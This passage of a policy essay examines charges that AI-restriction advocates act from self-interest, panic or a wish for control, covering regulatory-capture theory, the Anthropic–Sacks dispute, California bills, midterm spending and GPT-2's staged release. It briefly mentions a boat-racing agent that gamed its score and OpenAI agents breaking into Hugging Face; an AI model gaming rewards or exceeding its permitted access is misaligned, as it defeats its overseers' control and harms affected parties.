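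The 99–1 vote is encouraging for such an alliance, but its members only had to agree to remove a clause from a bill. To create a permission system, they would have to agree on who grants permission and on what grounds. Barnett did not object to people who say they support a delay for a different reason, and separate laws for superintelligence, electricity bills and children's chatbots would let each faction vote for what it wants without distorting the other laws. But a separate superintelligence law would lose the votes that supporters of the other causes might bring.

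## The charge that restriction serves its supporters' interests

Anthropic sells some of the most capable AI models in the world, and it also asks governments to regulate such models. Critics suspect that asking for regulation helps its sales. In their view, rules presented as safety measures would keep out start-ups and open-weight developers who might undercut the leading companies, and people who sincerely fear AI end up lobbying on those companies' behalf. The charge draws on two economists' theories of regulation, whose predictions can be checked against what companies have done.

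### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the regulation that governs them to their own advantage. In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

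Stigler argued that a powerful industry would want rules rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it, while a licensing rule keeps new firms out. An industry with enough political power will therefore try to control entry. When he wrote, for example, American aviation regulators had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938.

Established firms can also use rules to hold back a rival technology. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern for the roads would not explain the difference.

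"As a rule" is probably too strong, and a ProMarket essay marking the fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). American drug companies have to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which may well be good for patients. But large companies can afford the trials far more easily than small ones, so a rule can protect both the public and established firms.

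In 1976 Bruce Yandle, a government economist, began reviewing proposed regulations and expected to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many already knew plenty, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. He explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same laws because the closures brought them customers. The two groups didn't have to like or even talk to each other to support the same laws.

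Yandle later concluded that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it, according to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists*. If he is right, finding a bootlegger behind a law is weak evidence that the law is bad, because good laws also need bootleggers' support to last.

### How the theory reached AI

Marc Andreessen brought the comparison into the AI debate. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he described people who sincerely believe that AI threatens human survival as the Baptists. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a cartel of AI suppliers and protected it from start-ups and open-source competition. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thinks the big banks did after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank reforms in 2010. Those banks have grown, but that alone doesn't show that the law was the cause. Peltzman's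 view that compliance costs drove out many smaller banks supports the analogy better.

Andreessen also suspected many of the apparent Baptists, writing that anyone who receives a salary or grant for spreading alarm is probably a bootlegger. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen offered as evidence and found that it led to Stanford researchers who had identified many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. Andreessen's test would also apply to him, since his firm invests in AI companies.

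The best-known version of the charge followed a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was deeply afraid. He recalled a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which an AI system learned to steer a boat in a video game. It kept circling through the same high-scoring barrel and setting the boat on fire instead of finishing the race. He thought language models posed the same problem.

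A day after the speech appeared in Clark's newsletter, David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

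Clark's speech is a poor example of what Sacks described. Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and publish details about misaligned systems. These measures would not keep anyone out of the market, though small firms would need an exemption from the paperwork. A suspicious reader could point instead to his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

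The dispute continued in August 2026, when Sacks repeated the charge and warned of long queues of models waiting for approval, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors.

### What a fixed cost does

If a new law required every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on tests, lawyers and reports, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $20 million would spend half. The smaller company would probably close or sell itself.

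The large company can gain from the law even after paying the full $10 million. If it keeps 40 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, taking over one failed rival's customers brings in $8 million of profit, which is less than the cost, but taking over two rivals' customers brings in $16 million. An executive who did this sum could support the law without caring about safety.

If the law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, the $20 million company pays nothing, and the large one spends $10 million without driving out any small competitors. The cost is then highest relative to revenue for companies just above the threshold, at about 2%. Those companies may be the most likely to challenge the leaders, so an incumbent could still benefit a little.

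It is harder to exempt people from delay. If a licence takes six months, a large company can keep earning from the products it already sells, while a start-up with one product and eight months of cash might not survive. If small developers had to wait too, the queues that Sacks fears would therefore protect incumbents more than the paperwork would.

Kahn answers Sacks with a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who likes to say that a sandwich shop in San Francisco faces more regulation than OpenAI does. The city still has over 3,000 restaurants. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant is cheap compared with training a frontier model. The AI industry also has only a handful of leading companies, so losing even one or two challengers would matter much more.

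### Checking the predictions

If capture explains what AI companies want, they should support rules that burden their rivals more than themselves and resist rules that bind only the largest firms. California has tested the second prediction twice.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required safety testing for many models that cost more than $100 million to develop. Hardly any start-up could have afforded to build one. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, large parts of the industry fought the bill as hard as they could. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told Congress that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later his company was lobbying against the bill.

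Anthropic first opposed SB 1047, then helped to get it amended. Amodei wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was "not certain of this" (quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). The governor vetoed the bill.

The prediction held, but the result is awkward for Sacks, who accuses the industry's safety advocates of using their influence to obtain a restriction. Most of the companies used theirs to avoid one. Kevin Wei and colleagues found the same pattern when they interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The interviews recorded opinions rather than measuring capture, and they predate the current fight, but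 the experts' main worry was very different from Andreessen's.

California's second attempt became SB 53, a disclosure law, in September 2025. It makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that Anthropic supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it. Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back the bill, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

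Anthropic asked the legislature to exempt smaller companies, which is good evidence against the claim that it wanted to crush start-ups with compliance costs. Its own revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, well above the exemption threshold, while most of the start-ups Sacks was defending were far below it.

But the exemption doesn't completely clear Anthropic of self-interest. Anthropic already published safety protocols, so it was supporting a duty it largely met. It had been much less supportive of SB 1047, which Amodei thought too rigid. He was also concerned about appearances. He told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

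Stigler's own evidence makes size exemptions even less reassuring. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest only 3.8%. The quotas protected the whole industry at consumers' expense, and small firms got generous terms because they had votes and sympathy. Lawmakers tend to favour small firms even in regulation that an industry has captured. A revenue threshold that spares small companies therefore does not show that the industry had no influence on the rest of the rule.

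The first prediction fits Anthropic better in three other areas:

- *Chips.* Amodei wants stricter controls on exports to China. These would hold back Chinese laboratories, whose cheaper open-weight models compete with Anthropic's. On the other side, Anthropic says it has given up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies.
- *Open weights.* A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would cost Anthropic almost nothing, because it keeps its best models closed. A revenue threshold wouldn't help a start-up that relied on free models from a large company, since the ban would stop that company from releasing them. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights.
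- *Pace.* The effect of a slowdown depends on its form. A ceiling on capability would let followers catch up with the leader. If a rule instead halved everyone's rate of progress, a developer now four months behind would be eight months behind, and the leader would have twice as long to sell the better product.

The third case bears most directly on Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing. A writer for The Blaze (2026) objected that established companies can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers. A limit on everyone's rate of progress could protect whoever is ahead even if compliance were free. The risk of capture therefore depends partly on which kind of limit Amodei's proposed agreements would contain.

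### Supporters with nothing to sell

Accelerationists accuse the people who warn about AI of being a front for companies that want to crush their rivals, according to AFP's guide to the debate in The Standard (2026). If that were true, the warnings should come mainly from people who would profit. But many of the best-known ones come from academics such as Yoshua Bengio, or from campaigners such as Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have no laboratory to protect. Geoffrey Hinton used to work for Google. Tegmark also signed the statement accusing Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety, which he would be unlikely to do if he were a front for the company.

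Critics can answer that people have interests other than owning shares. Campaigners need donations, academics want attention, and the writer in The Blaze calls alarm about AI a route to celebrity and political influence. All of this may be true, but these interests wouldn't lead to rules that favour Anthropic in particular, because a campaigner who wants to stay in the news could get just as much publicity by attacking the company.

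The evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea of a front, but much less against Yandle's theory, in which the Baptists were sincere and helped the bootleggers anyway. Someone who thinks Hinton is completely honest can still expect lobbyists to rewrite any law his warnings help to pass.

### The left's version

Some critics on the left think the two industry camps are less opposed than they seem. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, compares two letters from July 2026. The first supported open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations initially signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and more than 270 had joined by early August. Employees of frontier companies wrote the second, *Pacing the Frontier*, four days after the first came out.

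Scott thinks the letters address different levels of the same industry. The open-weight letter would help companies embed AI throughout the economy and public life. The pacing letter could make the few companies that build frontier systems indispensable to defining those systems' dangers and writing the rules. In Scott's account, nobody gets to ask whether a school or a benefits office should use AI at all.

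According to AI Now, something like this has already happened. Most of the safety work that governments took up after 2023 was voluntary and led by industry. The American and British safety institutes, for instance, developed testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI. AI Now also criticised a 2025 Californian bill, SB 813, that would have let companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defence when sued for harm.

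This is a different kind of capture from the one Sacks describes. He fears strict rules that only large companies can meet, whereas AI Now fears weak rules that large companies write for themselves. AI Now has the better evidence so far, because voluntary standards already exist, while no licensing cartel has formed. It is less clear what governments should have done instead. When they began testing frontier models, developers had much of the expertise and controlled all access to the models, so a safety institute that refused to work with them would have had little to test. The sensible worry is who makes the final decision, and whether officials can make one the companies dislike.

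Scott's argument also proves less about the letters than it seems to. If opposite proposals both count as serving corporate power, we can't use a company's support for a proposal to judge which one is better. A slowdown and a wave of cheap open models would affect workers, prices and safety very differently, even if large companies benefited from both.

### The other side's money

Opponents of restriction have at least as much to gain. Investors in AI start-ups make money if those companies grow quickly, and OpenAI's president would profit from fewer limits on OpenAI.

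Nvidia's support for open weights fits Stigler's theory well. He observed that an industry wants the state to hold back substitutes for its product and encourage complements, so butter producers want less margarine and more bread. Free AI models complement Nvidia's chips, because everyone who downloads a model needs hardware to run it.

In the 2026 elections, each camp had its own network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million together.

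Anthropic and Amodei are among the funders of Public First, which wants stricter rules. Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution in February 2026. The table uses post-election figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
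| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, in an early count | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's better success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its largest clear victory was the defeat of Bores. It spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in strongly Republican South Carolina.

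These totals leave out most of what the same donors spent on politics. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions over the whole election cycle at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. People give to parties for many reasons, so it would be wrong to count all of this as money against AI rules. But these contributions show that the two networks' similar totals understate how much the wealthiest opponents of regulation can spend.

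Public First's spending is hard to reconcile with the simplest regulatory capture argument. Two of the candidates it helped elect, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, designed state AI laws, and Wiener's SB 53 applies to Anthropic itself. An incumbent might still spend money to support such laws if it expected them to burden its rivals more, or if a reputation for safety attracted customers. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives from sincere concern, because all three would lead to the same donation.

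Voters' distrust of AI doesn't depend on either network. Two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Amodei argues that companies have lost the public's trust by failing to deliver the benefits they promised, and that warnings from people like him are not the main cause.

### What a motive can prove

If someone found an email in which Amodei admitted that he wanted regulation only to hurt his competitors, that would be a good reason to stop relying on his word, but it would not show that AI is safe.

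The reason is easiest to see with numbers, again invented. Someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real. An honest company would warn about the danger 90% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it were not. When the honest company issues a warning, the chance rises to 50%:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

Suppose the chance that a danger is real is 10% before a company warns of it. A company that profits from alarm might issue the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, in which case the warning carries no information and the chance stays at 10%. If a company with mixed motives would warn 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, its warning raises the chance to about 14%. Learning about a company's motive can therefore cancel what its warning added, but it can't lower the chance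 below 10% unless the company is more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger.

The same reasoning applies to reassurances about AI. Jensen Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, so his confidence in AI should persuade people very little. Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight, and Anthropic's support for a law that exempts its small competitors is a modest example.

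Motives matter least when other people can check the evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face regardless of what anyone hoped to gain from publicising it, and people can debate the recorded events on their merits. But when a company reports tests on a model that nobody else has seen, outsiders have to trust its account, so its motives matter most. This is one reason to want independent evaluators inside the laboratories, and it applies more strongly to people who distrust Amodei.

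Even Andreessen writes that it isn't enough to identify the actors and "impugn their motives", and that both groups' arguments deserve an answer on their merits. But a few paragraphs later he questions the motives of people who fear extinction, because he considers their position unscientific and extreme. The writer in The Blaze is more consistent. He is suspicious of almost everyone who wants a slowdown, but accepts that a researcher's career and political connections can't settle the policy question.

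Proof that a company supports a rule out of self-interest is stronger evidence about the rule's design than about the danger it addresses. If a company that would be subject to a law helped to write it, legislators should check who is exempt, whether small developers have to wait for approval, who writes the tests, and whether the limits keep competitors from catching up with the leading company. They can then change whatever favors the company while keeping the law's protections for the public.

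A follower of Stigler would say this is naive, because the companies will still be lobbying after legislators have moved on. The choice would then be between a captured rule and no rule. A cartel of careful companies would be worth accepting to guard against human extinction, but probably not to guard against a modest rise in fraud. This assumes the captured rule makes the companies careful. If they also write the safety tests, the public could end up with a cartel and most of the original danger.

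## The charge that restriction comes from fear, ideology or a wish to control

Money explains little about why people like Geoffrey Hinton or the staff of MIRI favour restriction, since they have no model to sell. Critics say instead that they are panicking, that they put safety above everything else, that they belong to something like a religion, or that they want to decide what everyone else may use. One article often makes several of these charges, though they don't fit together well. For example, scheming for control takes the kind of judgement that a panicking person has lost.

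### Panic

The most careful account of AI alarm as a panic is *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* by Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024). They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology. They accept that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics discuss these calmly, but they object to scare tactics, which they think push lawmakers into rules that stop useful inventions.

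They trace the panic to June 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Early coverage of image generators and ChatGPT was mostly about copyright and cheating. Then in February 2023 a New York Times columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and by June the cover of Time carried the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". Competition gave each news outlet a reason to print something more outlandish than the last.

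Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list four signs of the panic mentality in a piece of writing:

- language about godlike technology or the end times
- repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings
- calls for sweeping intervention, such as surveillance of research or military force
- a tendency to ignore trade-offs

Some of the critics' examples fit the charge well. Michael Cuenco, writing in Compact in 2023, called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the name of the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

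The signs of panic are a better guide to tone than to bad judgement. If calling for sweeping intervention counts as a sign, anyone who concludes that the danger is very large will look panicked, however well they reasoned. The list of extreme rhetoric also includes Max Tegmark's claim that superintelligence would destroy people because it was competent and had the wrong goals, not because it had turned evil. That claim explains how the harm would come about, and people can reject it without calling it hysteria.

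Researchers could test whether concern about AI is a panic by checking whether it follows headlines or evidence. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines raised concern about catastrophe, as the panic theory predicts, but did not reduce other worries about AI. A panic should also fade, but most Americans still thought in October 2026 that AI was developing too fast. The polls can't separate panic from a reasonable reaction, though, because the press never stopped covering AI and by then people had real incidents to worry about.

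### Safety above everything

The charge of safetyism is about character, since no evidence about AI's benefits could change a true safetyist's mind.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks this charge misdescribes the people she knows. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she describes them as nerdy early adopters who are enthusiastic about the industrial revolution. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They like to calculate expected value and admire bets with a small chance of an enormous payoff.

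An easy test for safetyism is to ask someone what downsides would make them give up a restriction. Carlsmith passes because he accepts that the downsides of every available form of restraint could outweigh the benefits. Grace's favourite example of successful restraint was a ban on vaccine trials, and she knew the ban had lasted too long.

But calculating expected value can lead to the same behaviour as refusing to calculate. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. If the calculation includes only the 8 billion people now alive, the policy saves 8 million lives in expectation, and a long enough delay to medical research could cause more deaths than that. If it also includes 10 quadrillion people who might live later, the policy saves 10 trillion lives, over a thousand times the present population. Almost no harm to people alive today could then outweigh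 that benefit.

Someone who reasons this way weighs the trade-offs every time and always chooses safety. Clark (2024), writing as an insider in *Import AI 375*, worried that people who believe they are fighting for the human race see no reason to compromise and don't notice how unreasonable their ideas sound to others. The disagreement in such cases is about how much possible future people should count, and calling the cautious side timid doesn't help settle it.

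### A religion of the end times

Marc Andreessen called the AI risk movement a cult in 2023. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council places "AI doomers" in the long tradition of people who predict the end of the world. It cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such predictions.

The list of past predictions of human extinction could never include one that came true, because no one would have survived to record it. The list shows that people find these predictions attractive, which is a good reason to examine a new one carefully. It is much weaker evidence of how often warnings based on a particular technology are wrong.

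In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) observes that the leaders of apocalyptic movements usually say the great change may come soon or late, while their followers expect to live to see it. He finds this pattern in early Christianity, communism and the environmentalism of the last century, and now among people worried about AI. Yudkowsky, for example, has spoken against putting dates on superintelligence, but many of his followers constantly debate when it will arrive. Landau-Taylor adds that this pattern does not bear directly on whether a prediction is true.

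Supporters of AI safety sometimes accept the comparison with religion. Clark wrote in *Import AI 410* that many people go into AI policy for "fundamentally eschatological reasons", using a term for religious teaching about the end of the world. He meant that they literally think badly managed AI could end the world. His company favours much milder measures than MIRI does, but he has defended MIRI's staff as people who spent decades thinking about AI and arrived at a coherent position.

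In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue instead that seven overlapping movements supply the reasons for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost any intellectual task, and that these movements' ideas descend from twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL stands for the seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres also argue that talk of "safe AGI" helps the builders avoid accountability for the harm they do now.

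Andreessen wants to discredit limits on AI, but Gebru and Torres want developers to give up AGI and build systems for defined tasks that engineers can test. A developer who followed their advice would stop most frontier work. Historians can check the links Gebru and Torres describe between people, funding and ideas, but it is much harder to show that a particular researcher fears AI because of those links. An idea with bad origins can also still be correct.

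Landau-Taylor describes two cases in which members of the supposed cult changed their minds after events went against their beliefs, which one would not expect from a cult. The rationalists, the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing, originally hoped that training in clear thinking would make them exceptionally competent. He says the training didn't work and that they had dropped the idea by about 2017. He also reports that effective altruists stopped assuming they were more trustworthy than other people after Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their largest donors, was arrested for fraud in 2022. But neither belief was about AI destroying humanity, the belief that critics care about most.

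### A wish to decide for everyone else

In June 2026, The Dossier's *AI Is for All Americans, Not Just the Gatekeepers* used Ayn Rand's novella *Anthem* to criticize plans to give powerful AI only to "trusted parties" chosen by a "credentialed priesthood". The novella's hero rediscovers electric light and takes it to the World Council of Scholars, who want it destroyed because he worked without permission and because it threatens the Department of Candles. The article also compared central control of AI to the Chinese Communist Party's control, but said some supporters may be building it unintentionally.

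Landau-Taylor argues for a similar suspicion. He says delaying AI helps only if society will handle it better later. He thinks American institutions are getting less competent, so a delay of five or ten years would leave the decision to a worse government. He writes that delay makes sense for people who plan to take power themselves and need more time. As evidence that they are succeeding, he points to Jason Matheny, a longtime effective altruist who runs the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the American government. In 2023 effective altruism's main charitable fund, Open Philanthropy, gave RAND $10.5 million for work on AI governance, for Matheny to spend at his discretion.

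This argument leaves out the most common reason for delay. Carlsmith wants extra time so that researchers can make AI safer, and their work could succeed even if the government got no wiser. The network Landau-Taylor describes is real, and voters are entitled to know about it. But people who believe in a cause usually try to get jobs where they can advance it, so the appointments are weak evidence of what they would do with a monopoly on AI.

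Toner was on the board that dismissed Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023. Landau-Taylor thinks she may have instigated the dismissal, which he treats as an attempt by the movement to remove Altman. Toner denies that it was a safetyist plot and says the board acted because Altman was "not consistently candid".

David Krueger is a useful case because his plans are among the most drastic. Mattila, who interviewed him for *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, was sceptical of both doomsday scenarios and political overreach. Krueger spent six months helping to establish Britain's AI Safety Institute, left in early 2024, and has since described many of the methods in use as "silly". His new organisation, Evitable, wants enforceable international limits on what AI can do. He suggests that the most robust way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips. Governments, above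 all those of the United States and China, would enforce these measures.

These aims answer part of the charge. If nobody made the chips, Krueger would have no advanced AI to hand out to favoured users, and he proposes that governments, rather than Evitable, enforce the ban. But enforcing it would give those governments a great deal of power, whatever his motives. The charge of gatekeeping better fits a company that chooses which customers may use its strongest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

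Some insiders share the critics' worry about control. In 2024 Clark wrote that he was increasingly at odds with proposals to license AI developers or shut down development worldwide, because governments rarely give back the powers they receive. If the movement's members simply wanted power, they would probably not write many essays like his.

### Dynamism and stasis

Toner thinks the critics have noticed something real and described it badly. She found a better description in Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which opens with a 1995 episode of the CNN debate programme *Crossfire*. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against new technologies, had been invited to represent the left against the conservative host, Pat Buchanan, but the two men found they agreed that high technology was destroying jobs.

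Postrel concluded that left and right no longer described how people argue about the future, and proposed the categories of dynamism and stasis instead. Dynamism favours an open-ended society in which people experiment and compete under predictable rules, and nobody can foresee the results. Under stasis, as she defines it, a society changes only with permission from a central authority. This is very close to the definition of restrictionism.

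In her account, two groups favour stasis. Reactionaries value stability and want to restore an older way of life. Technocrats welcome the future as long as somebody is in charge of it, and they look for the "one best way", which everyone then has to follow. For instance, when American safety regulators required air bags in cars, they would not consider a letter from a driver who wanted to disconnect one only out of fear.

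The categories suit the present debate well. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon would have fitted into that episode of *Crossfire*. The cabinet department in Sanders's bill is a technocrat's solution, while the Compact writer who wants humans to remain the only ones with language is closer to a reactionary. Sorting people by whether they are for or against technology would put Dario Amodei and Marc Andreessen on the same side, because both love it.

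Toner doesn't think AI safety is inherently stasist, but she concedes that some of its proposals are. She cites Bostrom's claim that a general defence against civilisation-destroying inventions would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. She also points out that many people in the field assumed for years that having fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one, would be safer. Her other examples include nonproliferation and the 2023 push for licences to train frontier models. That August she helped run two workshops on how licensing might work, and concluded that it wasn't feasible at the time.

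Bostrom's defenders ask a critic of his what else could protect humanity from one of his "black balls", inventions that by default destroy the civilization that makes them. She answers that if such inventions exist, humanity is probably finished anyway. Many dangerous technologies are more likely to be "dark grey", meaning that their harm depends on how society handles them. A worldwide surveillance system would do damage even if no black ball ever appeared.

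Toner addresses the other half of her argument to dynamists. If AI killed people or took all decisions away from them, machines might go on inventing things, but nobody would be left to experiment or compete. A small group could also use AI to seize power and keep it. She therefore thinks dynamists have good reason to fear catastrophic misuse and loss of control. But she also thinks a government would have failed if it prevented both by concentrating power in its own hands.

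She admits that she has no full solution. She favors measures such as transparency, protection for whistleblowers, independent auditors and technologies that defend against other technologies. She also values open models but wants some friction before anyone releases a frontier one.

Toner's version seems the fairest of these criticisms because it addresses what a proposal would do without speculating about its supporters' psychology. But it doesn't settle which proposals are right. Trial and error works when people survive their errors and learn from them, and restrictionists think people might not survive an error with superintelligence. A consistent dynamist can accept central control of plutonium for the same reason. The dispute is about whether AI, or some part of it, is like plutonium in this respect.

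### The alarm over GPT-2

Critics who think people exaggerate the danger often cite OpenAI's GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It lists four malicious uses OpenAI could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

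OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure it was right. Clark, who wrote the announcement with Amodei and others, recalls that people saw it as odd marketing or a breach of academic norms. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made the case for release, though its author did not claim to know the answer.

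The company published larger versions in stages while outside researchers looked for problems.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version released (parameters) | What was known by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI had imagined the misuses but tested few of them |
| May | 355 million | Many other groups could train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2. In one test, 72% of people found its articles credible, against 83% for articles from The New York Times |
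| November | 1.5 billion | Readers rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the previous version |

OpenAI noted that in the August test, a person had picked some of the articles shown to readers, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that they could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. So misuse was possible, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of it by November. By then, some researchers thought the replications had made withholding the model pointless, according to MIT Technology Review.

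In September 2026, The Blaze used the episode to argue against Amodei's call for a slower pace, noting that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization". OpenAI never said GPT-2 would do that, but it did expect misuse to become more likely as the models' writing improved.

Five years later, Clark concluded that everything on OpenAI's list had happened, mostly with much better systems and with less effect than he had feared. The list had missed what was probably the most disruptive use so far, people churning out low-grade text to make money online. He took this to show that forecasters can be right about what a technology will do but wrong about the timing, scale and severity. He also thought OpenAI had done too few experiments to support its claims.

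A record of false alarms is a real weakness in any policy that relies on forecasts, but it is limited evidence that later models are harmless. GPT-2 was a weak model that sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Suppose a laboratory raises the alarm about ten models in a row, each much stronger than the last, and only the tenth is dangerous. Before the tenth, its record is nine false alarms out of nine. A laboratory whose models never become dangerous would have the same record, so people would have to test the tenth model to find out which situation they are in.

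The mistake also did fairly little harm, because OpenAI lifted the restriction within nine months. That is weak evidence against the idea that frightened people never give up a restriction. But a company can reverse its own decision far more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

Clark's strongest argument for the critics is that nobody can control a technology that gets more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. On his deliberately cautious estimates, training a model like GPT-2 cost about $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. He also suspects that withholding GPT-2 led other groups to copy it, partly to prove OpenAI wrong.

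### Did the warnings speed AI up?

Landau-Taylor makes the same accusation about the whole movement. He argues that its members inspired others to build superintelligence by telling people for two decades that it was possible and would be enormously powerful. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. OpenAI's founders drew on Yudkowsky's arguments, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. From 2015, effective altruists invited the leaders of AI laboratories to recruit at their conferences, and did not publicly criticise the laboratories until 2022.

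Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leading rationalists whether their campaign might encourage the research they feared. Both, he says, thought it plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk.

This is good evidence that the movement helped to start the leading laboratories, but much weaker evidence of how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result, since other companies had money and commercial reasons to build it. The accusation also contradicts some of the others. People who feared technology would not fund AI companies and send them recruits, and people who wanted to keep AI for themselves would not have advertised it so widely. If Landau-Taylor is right, the movement chose a terrible strategy, but the danger it warned about could still be real.

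He predicts that the same thing will happen with governments. Once campaigners persuade Washington that AI will decide the future, he expects the government to fund and organise AI research for the military instead of stopping it. Events so far fit this prediction only partly. President Trump has accepted that AI is decisive and rejected the warnings about it, but private companies still lead the research.

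### The same charges in reverse

Accelerationists face most of these charges too. A writer for the Genetic Literacy Project called Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* "more a religious catechism" than a manifesto, because so many of its sentences begin with "We believe". In his 2023 essay for a16z, his investment firm, Andreessen called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation". Disconnect treats his enthusiasm for AI as a replacement for the firm's earlier promotion of cryptocurrency. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, the manifesto accuses opponents of unrestricted AI of having blood on their hands, on the grounds that AI will save lives, which treats progress much as safetyists supposedly treat safety.

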